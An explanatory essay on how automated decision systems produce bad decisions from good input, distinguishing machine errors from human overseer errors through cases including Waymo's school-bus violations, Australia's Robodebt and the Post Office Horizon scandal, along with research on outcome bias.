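# Bad automated decisions from good input: machine errors and overseer errors

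## How a decision can go wrong when the input was right

An automated decision system is software that makes a decision or proposes one to a person. Some systems learn from data, and others apply hand-written rules. Public bodies and companies use both kinds to assess benefit claims, screen job applicants, approve credit and drive cars. A decision is inadequate when it fails a stated standard, such as factual correctness, the governing rule or fair treatment, given what anyone could have known at the time. This can happen even when the input was good, meaning that the facts were accurate, current and complete enough for the decision. Investigators tend to suspect the data first, often with good reason, but in these cases the fault lies in what the software did with the facts or with the overseer. The overseer is the person who can accept, change or stop the system's output, or whom the system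 asks for an answer.

### The Waymo school bus incidents

Both faults occurred within a few months in the fleet of Waymo, an Alphabet subsidiary that runs driverless taxis in several US cities, including Austin, Texas. Texas law requires drivers approaching a school bus with its stop signals on to stop and stay stopped. From the start of the 2025/2026 school year, the Austin school district reported Waymo vehicles passing buses while children were getting on or off. The district documented 19 violations, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. In one, a car stopped briefly, then drove on while a student was crossing the street. Schools in Atlanta recorded six more violations.

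In October 2025, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator for vehicle defects, opened an investigation in response to a media report about an incident in Atlanta on 22 September. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) describes how a car came out of a side street and stopped for a school bus, then steered around the front of the bus and drove down its whole left side, past the extended stop arm, while students were getting off on the right.

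Waymo explained the cause on 10 December 2025 in a recall filing, which the regulator published as NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software has features that keep a vehicle from holding up "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses. Those features had been in place for some time without producing this behaviour. Then a software release of 20 August 2025, which Waymo deployed broadly in mid-September, changed how the software predicts other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, a vehicle waiting for a school bus could compute that it was blocking that bus or another priority vehicle. The software then, in Waymo's words, "reasoned that it should proceed in order to cease impeding the other vehicle", and the car drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing. Keeping out of a bus's way is sensible when a city bus is about to pull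 out, but not when a school bus has stopped so that children can cross.

Waymo's engineers traced the behaviour in October, and between 5 and 17 November the company sent corrected software to all 3,067 affected vehicles. The corrected software no longer prioritises getting out of the way over staying still for a school bus with its signals on. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, all from 25 September to 14 November, and reported no collisions. The diagnosis is Waymo's own, and the regulator has since opened an inquiry into whether the repair was adequate.

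On 12 January 2026, eight weeks after Waymo finished the update, another of its vehicles passed a school bus in Austin, this time after a person gave its software a wrong answer. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal body that investigates transport accidents, published a first account in March, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). At about 7:55 in the morning, in clear weather and daylight, the bus stood in the right-hand lane of East Oltorf Street with red lights strobing and two stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three passenger vehicles then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo software sent a prompt to a remote assistance agent, an employee or contractor who helps vehicles from a distance. The prompt read: "is this a school bus with active signals?"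 A fourth passenger vehicle went by. The agent, who was in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The Waymo car then passed the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the vehicle behind followed it. Six vehicles passed in all, and nobody crashed.

The NTSB has not determined a probable cause, and its preliminary account does not report what the agent could see. According to Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024), agents can view live feeds from the exterior cameras and a 3D picture of what the car perceives, and they can rewind the available feeds. That is a general description from two years earlier, so it cannot establish what this agent saw that morning. Senator Edward J. Markey's staff, who investigated remote assistance at seven companies, asked in *Remote Back Seat Operators* whether a slow connection had given the agent outdated information. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) puts the median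 one-way delay for its US centres at about 150 milliseconds. A delay that short is unlikely to have hidden a stationary bus with its lights on, but the median does not rule out a slower connection in this case.

Later findings may change this account. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* gave 12 to 14 months as the likely length of the NTSB's inquiry, which would put its conclusions in early 2027, and none had appeared by early December 2026. On 9 November 2026, The Straits Times reported, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles because most of the incidents had happened after the company declared the repair complete. The query is to determine what caused those later incidents. Waymo answered that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. So far, a machine fault is well documented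 and a person's wrong answer is documented, but nobody has publicly established what caused the remaining violations.

### The chain from facts to final decision

A decision of this kind goes through four stages: input, system, overseer and final decision. The input is the information the system receives from the world or the case file, here the camera and sensor readings of a bus with its lights on. The system turns the input into an output, such as "stay" or "go", a risk score, or a proposed refusal. The overseer accepts, changes or stops the output. The final decision is what takes effect, when the car moves or the claimant gets the letter.

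In the autumn incidents, the vehicle had stopped or was stopping for the bus, so the software had evidently detected a reason to stop. It then produced the wrong output, and the car acted on it. Waymo mentions no remote agent in its account of the defect. In January, by contrast, the software held the car still, sent a question to a person, and decided to go after receiving an answer.

The overseer's place in the process depends partly on what the system is for. A decision-making system issues the decision itself, while a decision-support system makes a recommendation and a person decides. This distinction blurs in practice. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the data protection authority for EU institutions, gives the example of the Harm Assessment Risk Tool, which police in Durham, England, began using in 2017. The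 tool sorted suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final say over custody or rehabilitation, but they frequently followed the score.

If a person accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, which psychologists call automation bias, the process is in effect automated. The EDPS recommends that where people rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation using it should treat it as though it were running on its own and oversee it accordingly, though the EDPS does not reclassify support systems as decision-making systems. An investigator can therefore conclude little from how the procurement file labels the system. The useful evidence is how often the people with the final say departed from the recommendation, and what happened when they did.

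The EDPS defines oversight as the active involvement of at least one person who monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene. An organisation can require that person to approve every decision before it takes effect, as when a caseworker signs each refusal. Engineers often call this keeping a human "in the loop". Or the organisation can let decisions take effect by default while someone watches and steps in when something looks wrong, with the human "on the loop". Approval puts each case in front of a person, but they may not examine it. With monitoring, a bad decision goes through unless someone notices it in time.

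Waymo's arrangement fits neither description well. In a letter dated 17 February 2026 (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026), Waymo said that its agents do not continuously monitor vehicles. They respond to requests that the software initiates, usually for a matter of seconds, and then return to a general pool. Waymo said about 70 agents were on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or roughly 43 vehicles per agent. An overseer who waits for requests can help only with difficulties that the software detects. If the software computes with confidence that a car is blocking a school bus, it sends no request, and no one gets the chance to object. The EDPS considers it a flawed assumption that systems will hand over control in unusual situations, because a system may have no mechanism for doing so, or its uncertainty may not trigger a handover.

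The overseer's powers also differ between companies. Tesla's remote operators can take direct control of a car as a last resort, with its speed capped at 10 miles per hour, according to Tesla's letter in the collection from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. An operator who does this makes the driving decision, while a Waymo agent who types "No" gives the software a fact to use in making that decision.

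### Four outcomes, and the wrong answer

When a system produces an output and an overseer then accepts or overrides it, there are four possible outcomes.

| | Overseer accepts the output | Overseer overrides the output |
|---|---|---|
| **Output adequate** | The adequate decision stands | Wrongful override: an inadequate decision replaces an adequate output |
| **Output inadequate** | Wrongful acceptance: the machine error stands | Correction, if the replacement is adequate |

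When the input was good, an inadequate output is a machine error, so every case in the bottom row starts with one. The overseer then accepts the output or rejects it. The bottom right cell includes a condition because an overseer can notice that an output is wrong and still replace it with another wrong decision. In the top right cell, the output was adequate and the overseer overrode it. One cause is algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject an output because a machine produced it. A Durham officer who followed a mistaken "high risk" score would belong in the bottom left cell, and one who set aside a sound score and decided badly would belong in the top right.

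The autumn school bus incidents belong in the bottom row, but do not strictly fit either column. As in wrongful acceptance, the output was inadequate and took effect, but as far as Waymo's account goes, nobody was shown it. It is better to reserve "wrongful acceptance" for cases in which a person had the chance to act, and to record these incidents as machine errors that no one reviewed. Otherwise an investigator will look for a careless overseer when the organisation had not provided any overseer.

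The January incident is harder to classify. The car had rightly stopped, and it moved again after an agent wrongly answered a question of fact. This resembles a wrongful override, but the software made the final decision, and the agent perhaps did not know how it would use the answer. The table covers only cases where the machine decides first and a person has the final say. This case needs a separate entry beside the table, "wrong answer", for when the system requests information from the overseer, receives an incorrect reply, and acts on it.

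After a wrongful override, an investigator asks why the overseer distrusted the output, while after a wrong answer, the investigator asks what the overseer could see, how long they had and how the question was worded. The question on 12 January, "Is this a school bus with active signals?", combines two questions, whether the vehicle is a school bus and whether its signals are on. A bare "No" does not show which of them the agent was denying. Nothing the NTSB has published establishes that the wording misled anyone, but this detail would be lost if the file recorded only "human error".

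An agent's wrong answer does not explain why the system relied on it. Waymo told Senator Edward J. Markey that its software decides whether to use or reject what an agent offers. All seven companies in the inquiry gave some assurance that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, but his office took the January incident as a reason to doubt them. That doubt is partly justified, because the car had detected the bus and already stopped for it, and a needless wait is far less harmful than driving past children. However, a system that requests help because it cannot tell what to do has little basis for rejecting the reply, and requesting help would be pointless if it routinely ignored replies. If the software had enough evidence of its own to reject the "No", the incident involved a machine error as well as the agent's error. The public record does not yet show how strong that evidence was.

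### When the input is no longer the suspect

Good data can still produce bad results. The programmers' saying "garbage in, garbage out" warns only that bad data will produce bad results, and an investigator who assumes that good data will produce good ones will keep rechecking the data after ruling them out as the cause. In the autumn incidents, that would have meant checking lenses, reviewing the labels on training images and perhaps collecting more pictures of school buses. According to Waymo's recall filing with NHTSA, the sensors remained fully functional while the vehicles drove past. The problem was the software's prediction about who was in whose way and the priority it gave that prediction, and better pictures of buses would not have changed either.

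Input here means the facts as they first entered the whole chain of decision-making. The false prediction went into the part of the software that chooses the manoeuvre, and the agent's "No" went into the software as a false fact, so both could be called bad input to the next step. But if every step's output counts as input to the next, any error can be called an input error, and the term no longer helps anyone find the fault. Anything the software or the overseer added later is therefore not input, and the overseer, or the people who built the software and organised the oversight, must account for it.

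The overseer complicates this boundary because the overseer and the software often receive different input. If the agent's video feed had frozen on 12 January, the car's input would have been good and the agent's bad, and blaming the agent would be a mistake. Where the two inputs differ, an investigator therefore has to check that each was good. The published evidence allows only one of those checks for the January incident.

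The repair, the person responsible and the number of people affected all depend on which link failed. The autumn fault was in a software release running on 3,067 vehicles, any of which could repeat it at a school bus under the same conditions. Waymo builds and operates the system, so it was clearly responsible, and the repair was new code. In January, one agent in Michigan gave a wrong answer about one bus, and changing how the car ranks its priorities would not correct an agent's answer. Possible repairs include training agents, giving them a clearer view, asking two questions instead of one, or requiring the car to stay stopped when the answer conflicts with its own cameras. The agent should answer for the error if the picture was clear and the agent was careless, but the company should if the screen or prompt would have misled anyone. A misleading screen or prompt also affects more people,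 because every agent in the pool works with the same tools.

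## Checking the input and saying what was wrong with the decision

Before blaming the software or the overseer, an investigator has to rule out bad input and then say which standard the decision failed. Both steps require the record as it stood on the day of the decision. Claimants send corrections and caseworkers update entries afterwards, so a file printed a year later may contain facts that nobody had at the time.

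### Four tests for the input

Suppose a council's software refuses a tenant's June claim for help with the rent. The investigator applies four tests to each fact the software used or should have used.

| Test | What the investigator compares | How the rent claim could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | The record with the world | The file puts the rent at £600, but the tenancy agreement says £900 |
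| Current | The date of the fact with the date of the decision | The file shows wages from a job that the tenant lost in April |
| Complete | The facts on file with the facts this decision needs | The rules count children, and the file omits a child who moved in last year |
| Read as recorded | The value a person entered with the value the software used | A clerk types 3 April as 03/04, and the software reads 4 March |

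After finding a wrong fact in the input, the investigator corrects it and runs the same version of the software again. If the software now approves the claim, the refusal depended on the wrong fact. If it still refuses, the investigator checks how the software processed the facts. Anything the software computes after reading a value correctly counts as processing, as when Australia's Robodebt scheme averaged a year's income over fortnights to calculate welfare debts.

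Completeness is the hardest test, because no file contains everything. The textbook chapter *When is automated decision making legitimate?* gives the example of an insurer that charges the owner of a bright red sports car more because such cars have more accidents. The owner, who is a highly skilled driver, objects. The insurer could have discovered this skill by putting a recording device in the car, but such devices cost money and intrude on privacy. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer, whose work the chapter discusses, argues that decision makers may rely on limited information when the cost of getting more would far exceed the benefit. The chapter replies that many people would gladly volunteer the missing fact with little effort or expense if the automated process had a place for it, and that an organisation weighing only its own costs ignores what the applicant loses. These arguments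 together suggest that a file is incomplete if the missing fact could have changed the decision and someone could have supplied it at reasonable cost, counting the applicant's losses as well as the organisation's.

A fact can also be missing because the form had no place for it. The chapter describes software that assessed whether ill people qualified for a caregiver paid by the state. The form had a field for foot problems. After visiting an amputee, an assessor entered that there were none, which was literally true but very misleading.

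The investigator can find out whose fault such a gap is by trying to enter the missing fact on a blank copy of the form. If the form had a field for amputations and the assessor skipped it, the assessor made an input error, and correcting the record repairs it. If the form had no such field, its designers are at fault, and every amputee who applies will have the same problem until the designers change the form. The software worked from incomplete facts in both cases, so strictly speaking this is not a machine error. But if the investigator reports only "bad data", the organisation would retrain its assessors when it may need to redesign the form.

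### Where the system begins

Many decisions rely on a number that another organisation's software has computed. Suppose a credit agency holds a correct repayment history but its software turns that history into a score that is far too low. A bank's software then refuses the applicant, as the bank's rules require. If only the bank's software is under investigation, the input was bad and the software worked, but if the investigation includes the agency's software, the input was good and the agency's software made a machine error.

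In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) had to draw this kind of boundary for legal purposes. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that automatically computes how likely a person is to meet future payments. Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and significantly affect someone. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), nobody disputed that SCHUFA produced its scores automatically, or that refusing credit is the kind of decision Article 22 covers. It was less clear whether a score counts as a decision, since it is the bank that refuses the loan.

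The court held that a credit score is itself a decision when the lender draws strongly on it. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the court's reasoning that a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases", and that treating the score as mere preparation would leave a gap in legal protection. On this reasoning, the same score could be a decision when one bank relies heavily on it, but not when another bank treats it as one of several factors.

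The court drew its boundary to protect the applicant, but an investigator looking for the fault should start further back, with the facts that first entered the chain, and repeat the four tests wherever one organisation passes information to another. A finding of "bad input" is incomplete until the investigator has identified where the information went wrong. A score must also be checked against the outcomes of a group, because one person's outcome can't show whether a probability was accurate. If the agency gives a large group of people a 95% chance of repaying, about 95% of them should repay.

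The overseer's input has to pass the same four tests, which the investigator can apply to a log or an image of the screen. The overseer may have worked from a summary, an older copy of the file or a faulty display. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), for example, describes child-welfare staff who saw incorrect risk scores.

### Naming the standard

Once the input is clear, the investigator has to say what was wrong with the decision. "The algorithm got it wrong" could mean that the decision failed any of four standards:

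- **The facts.** The decision depended on something true or false, such as whether the tenant's income was below the limit, and got it wrong.
- **The governing rule.** The decision broke a law, policy or contract that bound whoever made it.
- **Expert consensus.** No fact was available yet and no rule settled the matter, but competent practitioners with the same information would have agreed on a different decision.
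- **Fair treatment.** The decision treated similar people differently, or relied on something that should not have counted.

Fair treatment is the least definite of these. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* draws on the philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman, who distinguish two ways a decision can be arbitrary. One is inconsistency, as when two people with identical files get different answers because different officials handled them. The other is the lack of a good reason. A coach who picks a running team by the colour of the runners' shoes is arbitrary even if he does it the same way every time. Software largely prevents inconsistency because it applies one scheme to everyone, but it does so even when there is no good reason for the scheme.

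A decision can pass one standard and fail another. Suppose a woman's husband dies, her finances suffer, and her car insurer's software raises her premium. People in financial hardship may be more likely to claim after a minor accident, so the software's estimate of her risk could be right. But many US states limit how far insurers may take into account "extraordinary life circumstances" such as the death of a spouse. In those states, the higher premium can be right on the facts and still break the law. In a state without such a law, it would pass both standards, but she could still argue that it is unfair to charge her for something she could not control.

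A finding that a decision was wrong should name the standard it failed to meet and the source of that standard. This matters most when the complaint is that the decision was made for no good reason. US government bodies are often legally required to have a rational basis for their decisions, but companies often are not, so a complaint about a company may be morally sound even though no rule supports it.

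### Bad decisions and bad results

A decision can meet every applicable standard and still turn out badly. Suppose a lender approves 1,000 applicants, each with a 5% chance of defaulting. It makes £100 on each repaid loan and loses £1,000 on each default. The lender can expect to make about £95,000 from 950 repaid loans and lose about £50,000 on 50 defaults, so approving everyone is the right decision and earns about £45,000. The defaults do not make any of the approvals wrong, because on the day of approval the files of the people who later defaulted looked no worse than the rest, and the lender could have avoided those losses only by refusing everyone.

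Conversely, a lender that approves someone with a 60% chance of default, on the same terms, has decided badly even if the borrower repays in full. Investigators rarely see these cases because nobody complains about them.

Results are informative when there are enough of them. If 1,000 borrowers each have a 5% risk of default and default independently of one another, the expected number of defaults is 50, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.05 × 0.95), or about 7. Anything from about 36 to 64 defaults would be unremarkable, but 90 would give the lender reason to suspect that the true risk was higher than 5%, or that something such as a factory closure had hit many borrowers at once. A single default gives almost no such evidence.

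This reasoning can also excuse too much. Screening tools that predict which children are at risk of abuse typically score between 0.7 and 0.8 on a measure called AUC, according to *When is automated decision making legitimate?*. Given one child who will suffer abuse and one who will not, a tool with that score ranks the first as the higher risk 70% to 80% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Parents who lose a child to foster care because of a false alarm are still harmed, even if the prediction was the best available. In such a case, the decision to examine may be the agency's earlier choice to rely on predictions of that quality for something so serious.

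### Outcome bias

People tend to judge a decision by its result, which psychologists call outcome bias. In the founding experiment, reported in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) gave 20 students at the University of Pennsylvania 15 short medical cases. In one case, a 55-year-old man with a heart condition could have an operation that would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decides to go ahead. The operation succeeds in one version of the case, and the man dies in another.

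The students rated the decision on a scale from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). Baron and Hershey told them to judge the quality of the thinking behind it. The students already had the odds, so the result gave them no further information about whether the physician had chosen well. They still gave him an average of 0.85 when the patient lived and −0.05 when the patient died. Across 140 pairs of ratings for cases that differed only in their result, the students rated the success higher in 44%, the failure higher in 9%, and the two equally in the rest. Every student saw both versions, and many said they had remembered their earlier rating and repeated it, which probably made the effect look smaller than it was.

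The finding from twenty students has held up in a larger sample. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the heart case online with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version. Participants rated the physician's decision 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a failure. The gap is wider than in 1988, but the researchers warn against comparing the sizes directly because they changed the design and used only one scenario. Only 44 participants said the result should not count, and even they rated the decision 1.71 after a success and 0.96 after a failure. Most of the others thought the result should count. Telling reviewers to ignore the result is therefore unlikely to be enough, since many will not see why they should, and those who do may still be influenced by it.

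Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran a harder test in their survey of 2,058 Americans for *Twin-2K-500*, a dataset for simulating how individual people answer questions. In their version of the heart case, the successful operation carried an 8% risk of death and the failed one carried a 2% risk. The physician whose patient died had therefore taken the smaller risk for the same benefit. Participants still rated him lower, at 0.88 against 1.66, and the same participants did so again about four weeks later.

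Results also affect how people see automated decisions. In *Artificial fairness?* (Hobson, Yesberg and colleagues, 2021), people read about police decisions made by an officer or an algorithm, followed by either a fall in crime or no change. Those who read about a successful use of the algorithm trusted the decision more, and that trust increased their support for police use of algorithms. The bias may not affect every kind of judgment. In a 2010 study, chance results swayed people's ratings of how ethical a decision was, but *Replication of Gino, Shu, and Bazerman (2010, Study 2)* did not confirm the finding.

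In real investigations, case files rarely state the odds, so a reviewer also has to estimate them, a difficulty that Baron and Hershey deliberately removed. People who know that something happened tend to think it was more likely than it had seemed beforehand, which is called hindsight bias. In *Looking back on the London Olympics*, Blank, Diedenhofen and Musch treat hindsight bias and outcome bias as independent, which suggests that correcting one would leave the other in place. A reviewer might estimate the odds fairly and still rate the decision lower because the patient died.

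The Colorado Division of Probation Services' *Trust the process not the product* (2019) advises supervisors who review cases to consider what was known at the time before they give feedback on a decision. An organisation can also keep the result out of the file until the reviewer has judged the decision. Baron and Hershey accept that a result is fair evidence about a decision when the reviewer knows less than the decision maker did. If a bank has no record of why it approved a loan, a default is a reason to ask about the approval. But once the reviewer has all the information the bank had, the default is no further evidence that the approval was wrong.

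### Disagreement without a right answer

The law firm Debevoise & Plimpton argues that many decisions, unlike those discussed so far, give the investigator no standard to apply. It also argues that rules requiring human review are flawed where they imply that the machine must be wrong whenever a person disagrees with it. A mole is either cancerous or not, but no test will show who deserves a job interview. If a bank refuses a loan, nobody will learn whether the applicant would have repaid it. The better choice may also depend on the bank's goals, such as reaching new borrowers. In such cases, the firm says, it is difficult to call either the person or the machine right or wrong.

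The firm is right that a disagreement does not by itself show who made the mistake. But the interview may have no right answer, whereas the loan decision depends on whether the applicant would have repaid, which nobody can observe after a refusal. A bank cannot check a single refusal, but it can check refusals as a group by lending to a random sample of the people it would normally turn away. If the software estimated their risk of default at 30% and only 6% default, it overestimated the group's risk, although nobody can tell which of the other refusals were mistakes.

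The argument holds best for cases like choosing between two strong candidates for one interview slot. If both meet the requirements and the employer considered only permissible grounds, either choice is adequate. A recruiter who prefers the candidate the software ranked second has neither corrected an error nor made one.

A rule can settle a disagreement that looks like a matter of taste. If a job requires a nursing licence and only one of two candidates has it, a recruiter and software that choose different candidates cannot both be right. Fairness can also be a reason to question two decisions together when neither is clearly wrong alone. Either inviting or rejecting a borderline candidate is defensible, but inviting one and rejecting another with an identical application needs an explanation.

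Debevoise & Plimpton also borrow an example from David Robinson's book *Voices in the Code*, in which one patient scores 9.542 for a kidney transplant and another scores 9.541. The firm calls the two effectively equal and says some other method should decide between them. That is a good argument about how to write the rule, but if the current rule gives the kidney to the patient with the higher score, an official who gives it to the other patient has broken the rule, however small the difference. The investigator should record that breach and, separately, that the rule needs changing.

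Later facts can show that a judgment was wrong without showing that the decision based on it was a mistake. A biopsy shows whether a mole was cancerous, and so whether the doctor or the machine identified it correctly. But a doctor can be right to order a biopsy of a doubtful mole that turns out to be harmless. As the firm points out, an unnecessary biopsy costs some money and is inconvenient, while a missed cancer can kill. Similarly, the lender was right to approve borrowers who later defaulted.

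The investigator should therefore conclude that there was "no right answer" only after trying all four standards. In such cases, the investigator should count an override as neither a correction nor a wrongful override, because either label would imply that there was a right answer. The organisation can make these cases less common by stating its aims in advance. For example, a bank that writes down how much default risk it will accept from new borrowers gives its staff, its software and any later investigator a standard to apply.

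## Finding the machine's error

When the facts were sound and the decision still failed its standard, the investigator examines the software. The investigator first replays the case by running the same version of the software on the same facts. If the output matches the one on file, the investigator can reproduce the fault and study it. If it does not match, someone may have changed the software, a setting or the record, or the software may give different answers on different runs. An organisation that has discarded the version it used cannot replay the case, and the investigator should say so in the findings.

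A replay shows where the output came from but not whether it was right, because most software repeats its errors exactly. Five other tests give the investigator something to compare the output with.

| Test | What the investigator does | What the test can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Replay the case | Runs the same version on the same facts | Any error that the software repeats |
| Recompute by hand | Works out the answer from the law or policy, without looking at the code | Faults in models that follow no written rule |
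| Change one fact | Alters a single fact and runs the case again | Faults that do not depend on that fact |
| Run a second implementation | Has another team program the same rule, then compares the outputs | A misreading that both teams share |
| Compare groups | Checks the outputs for many people against their real needs or outcomes | An error in one person's case |
| Repeat the run | Submits identical facts many times | Errors that are the same every time |

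### Robodebt and the averaged income

Robodebt, which began as a pilot in 2015, was an Australian government scheme for recovering welfare payments from people suspected of under-reporting their wages. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes how it worked. The software took a person's annual earnings from tax records and divided them equally among 26 fortnights. It then compared this average with what the person had reported for each fortnight on benefits. Where the average was higher, the agency invited the person to prove that they had not under-reported. If they could not, it demanded repayment.

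Suppose someone earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and earns nothing afterwards. She reports every fortnight correctly. Her annual earnings are 13 × $2,000 = $26,000, an average of $26,000 ÷ 26 = $1,000 a fortnight.

| | Fortnights 1–13 | Fortnights 14–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Earned and reported | $2,000 | $0 |
| Average used by the software | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Apparent under-reporting | None | $1,000 |

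Suppose a simplified benefit pays $600 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar earned above $150. She rightly received nothing while she was working and $600 a fortnight afterwards. The imaginary income of $1,000 a fortnight would have reduced her benefit by $425, so the software calculates a debt of 13 × $425 = $5,525. She owes nothing. Her reports add up to the $26,000 in the tax records, and the whole discrepancy comes from dividing that total by 26.

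The scheme also checked only for fortnights in which the average exceeded the reported income. By the same averaging, she would have been entitled to $175 a fortnight during the months when she was earning $2,000 and receiving no benefit, but the scheme would never credit her with that money.

Averaging gives the right answer for someone whose wages never vary. But Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the royal commission on the scheme, points out in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that many benefit recipients do not work standard full-time hours. Students are especially likely to have uneven earnings over a tax year, because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide.

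An investigator can find this fault by doing the calculation by hand. The royal commission found that averaging did not follow the method of calculating income that the Social Security Act required. That method uses the person's earnings in each fortnight, which an annual total does not show, so the investigator would have to stop and find the payslips. The software continued without them, using an average in place of actual earnings.

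Comparing the code with its specification would not have revealed the error, because the specification called for averaging. Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation, but the proposal that went to Cabinet in March 2015 mentioned neither the averaging nor the legal obstacle. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that one official had intentionally misled colleagues who were preparing that proposal, and that in 2017 another had intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies. It cleared four other people of corrupt conduct. The Ombudsman concluded in April 2017 that the scheme was operating consistently with the law, and the scheme ran for more than two years after that. An investigator should therefore do the hand calculation from the statute rather than from the agency's account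 of it.

The government kept using averaging until its chief legal adviser, the Solicitor-General, advised in September 2019 that aspects of it broke the law. Two months later the government stopped raising debts on averaged income alone, and in 2020 it reduced to zero every debt that relied even partly on averaging. By then it had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, according to the Federal Court of Australia's judgment in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021).

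Redress took longer than the scheme had lasted. The government repaid what it had collected and settled a class action, which distributed about A$112 million in 2022. Evidence from the royal commission then led to the case being reopened. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, Beach (2026) set aside the first settlement and approved a new one. The Commonwealth will pay a further A$475 million in compensation under the new settlement, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. In *Robodebt compensation payments to be exempt from tax*, the Department of Social Services expected payments to begin before the end of 2026. AAP's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* reports that the total cost to the government is more than A$2.4 billion and that some of the people affected went without food or died by suicide.

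The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that agencies let independent experts examine their business rules and algorithms. If Robodebt's rules had been public, any welfare lawyer could have done the calculation above in 2015.

### A discretion missing from the code

The code in the next Australian case was probably lawful when its programmers wrote it. Under the Targeted Compliance Framework, people on unemployment benefits must complete tasks such as attending appointments and applying for jobs. Those who repeatedly fail enter a "Penalty Zone". After a third failure there, they can lose their payment, which means going without four weeks of income and having to apply again.

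Until April 2022, the statute required an official to impose the penalty after finding that a person had no reasonable excuse for the failure. Parliament then changed "must" to "may" in the statute, so the official also had to consider whether cancellation was the right response to that person's failure. The bill's explanatory material gave the example of a job seeker who misses a morning appointment but turns up later that day.

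The law had given officials discretion, but nobody changed the software, and the process had no step at which they could use it. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) describes how an official still recorded only that there was no reasonable excuse, and the system immediately cancelled the payment. The Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) reports 985 unlawful cancellations affecting 964 people between 8 April 2022 and 4 July 2024.

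The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR), which makes the policy, believed that the amendment only described existing practice. Its policy staff assumed that its lawyers understood the automation, and the lawyers assumed that the policy staff understood the amendment. Services Australia, the agency that pays benefits, asked about the removal of "must" and called a meeting on the draft "critically important". DEWR replied that it did not intend to change the process, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman found no record of further objections.

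Later checks missed the problem for the same reason. Services Australia had a quality system for finding decisions that the legislation did not support, but its staff assumed that the legislation supported automatic cancellation. DEWR tested new releases of the software against outdated business rules. External lawyers noticed the error in September 2023 while advising on another matter. DEWR took almost ten more months to pause the cancellations, and 45 people then lost payments automatically under a related provision.

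Two tests would have found the missing discretion on the day the law changed. The first is a hand calculation, in which the investigator marks every "may" in the statute and looks for the person who makes that choice and the screen where they record it. In this case, neither existed. The second is to change one fact at a time and compare the results. If someone who missed an appointment but came back that afternoon gets the same result as someone who never came back, and no other change affects the result either, the process leaves out circumstances that the law requires someone to consider.

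These tests show that the decisions broke the governing rule, but not what a lawful decision would have been, because an official who weighed the circumstances might still have cancelled some of the payments. By 1 December 2025 DEWR had recommended immediate compensation for 651 people. The Commonwealth Ombudsman considered DEWR's approach unfair, partly because people had to find old records to prove losses that the agencies had caused.

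According to DEWR's *An update on the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), human decision-makers are to consider each person's circumstances before imposing any such penalty. Penalties under the amended provision were still on hold in late October 2026, when DEWR restarted two other parts of the framework and said it expected the rest to resume in early 2027.

### Defects that nobody intended

In both Australian cases the software did what the departments wanted, but a defect can make software do something nobody wanted. The most serious British example is the Post Office's Horizon system, accounting software built by the company that became Fujitsu's UK services arm. The Post Office began installing it in branches in 1999. Many branches belonged to subpostmasters, self-employed people whose contracts made them responsible for missing money. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office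 demanded that they pay it, and prosecuted many of them for theft or false accounting.

A fault found in 2015 at Dalmellington, in Scotland, shows how Horizon could report a shortfall when no money was missing. A subpostmaster was transferring £8,000 in cash to a smaller branch. She scanned the pouch and confirmed the transfer, but the screen did not clear, so she pressed the key again. Horizon recorded the same pouch four times, as £32,000 instead of £8,000, and she appeared to be £24,000 short.

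The accounting system was at fault for accepting a single pouch's barcode four times, even if the extra key presses could be called bad input. The High Court examined this defect and many others in *Bates v Post Office* in 2019 and held that early versions of Horizon were not remotely robust.

Finding a defect of this kind requires an independent record. A cash count, a paper receipt or the other branch's ledger would each have shown a single transfer of £8,000. Subpostmasters often could not check the system well against such records, because they had limited access to its logs. English courts also presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence to the contrary, and Fujitsu and the Post Office held the logs that might have provided that evidence.

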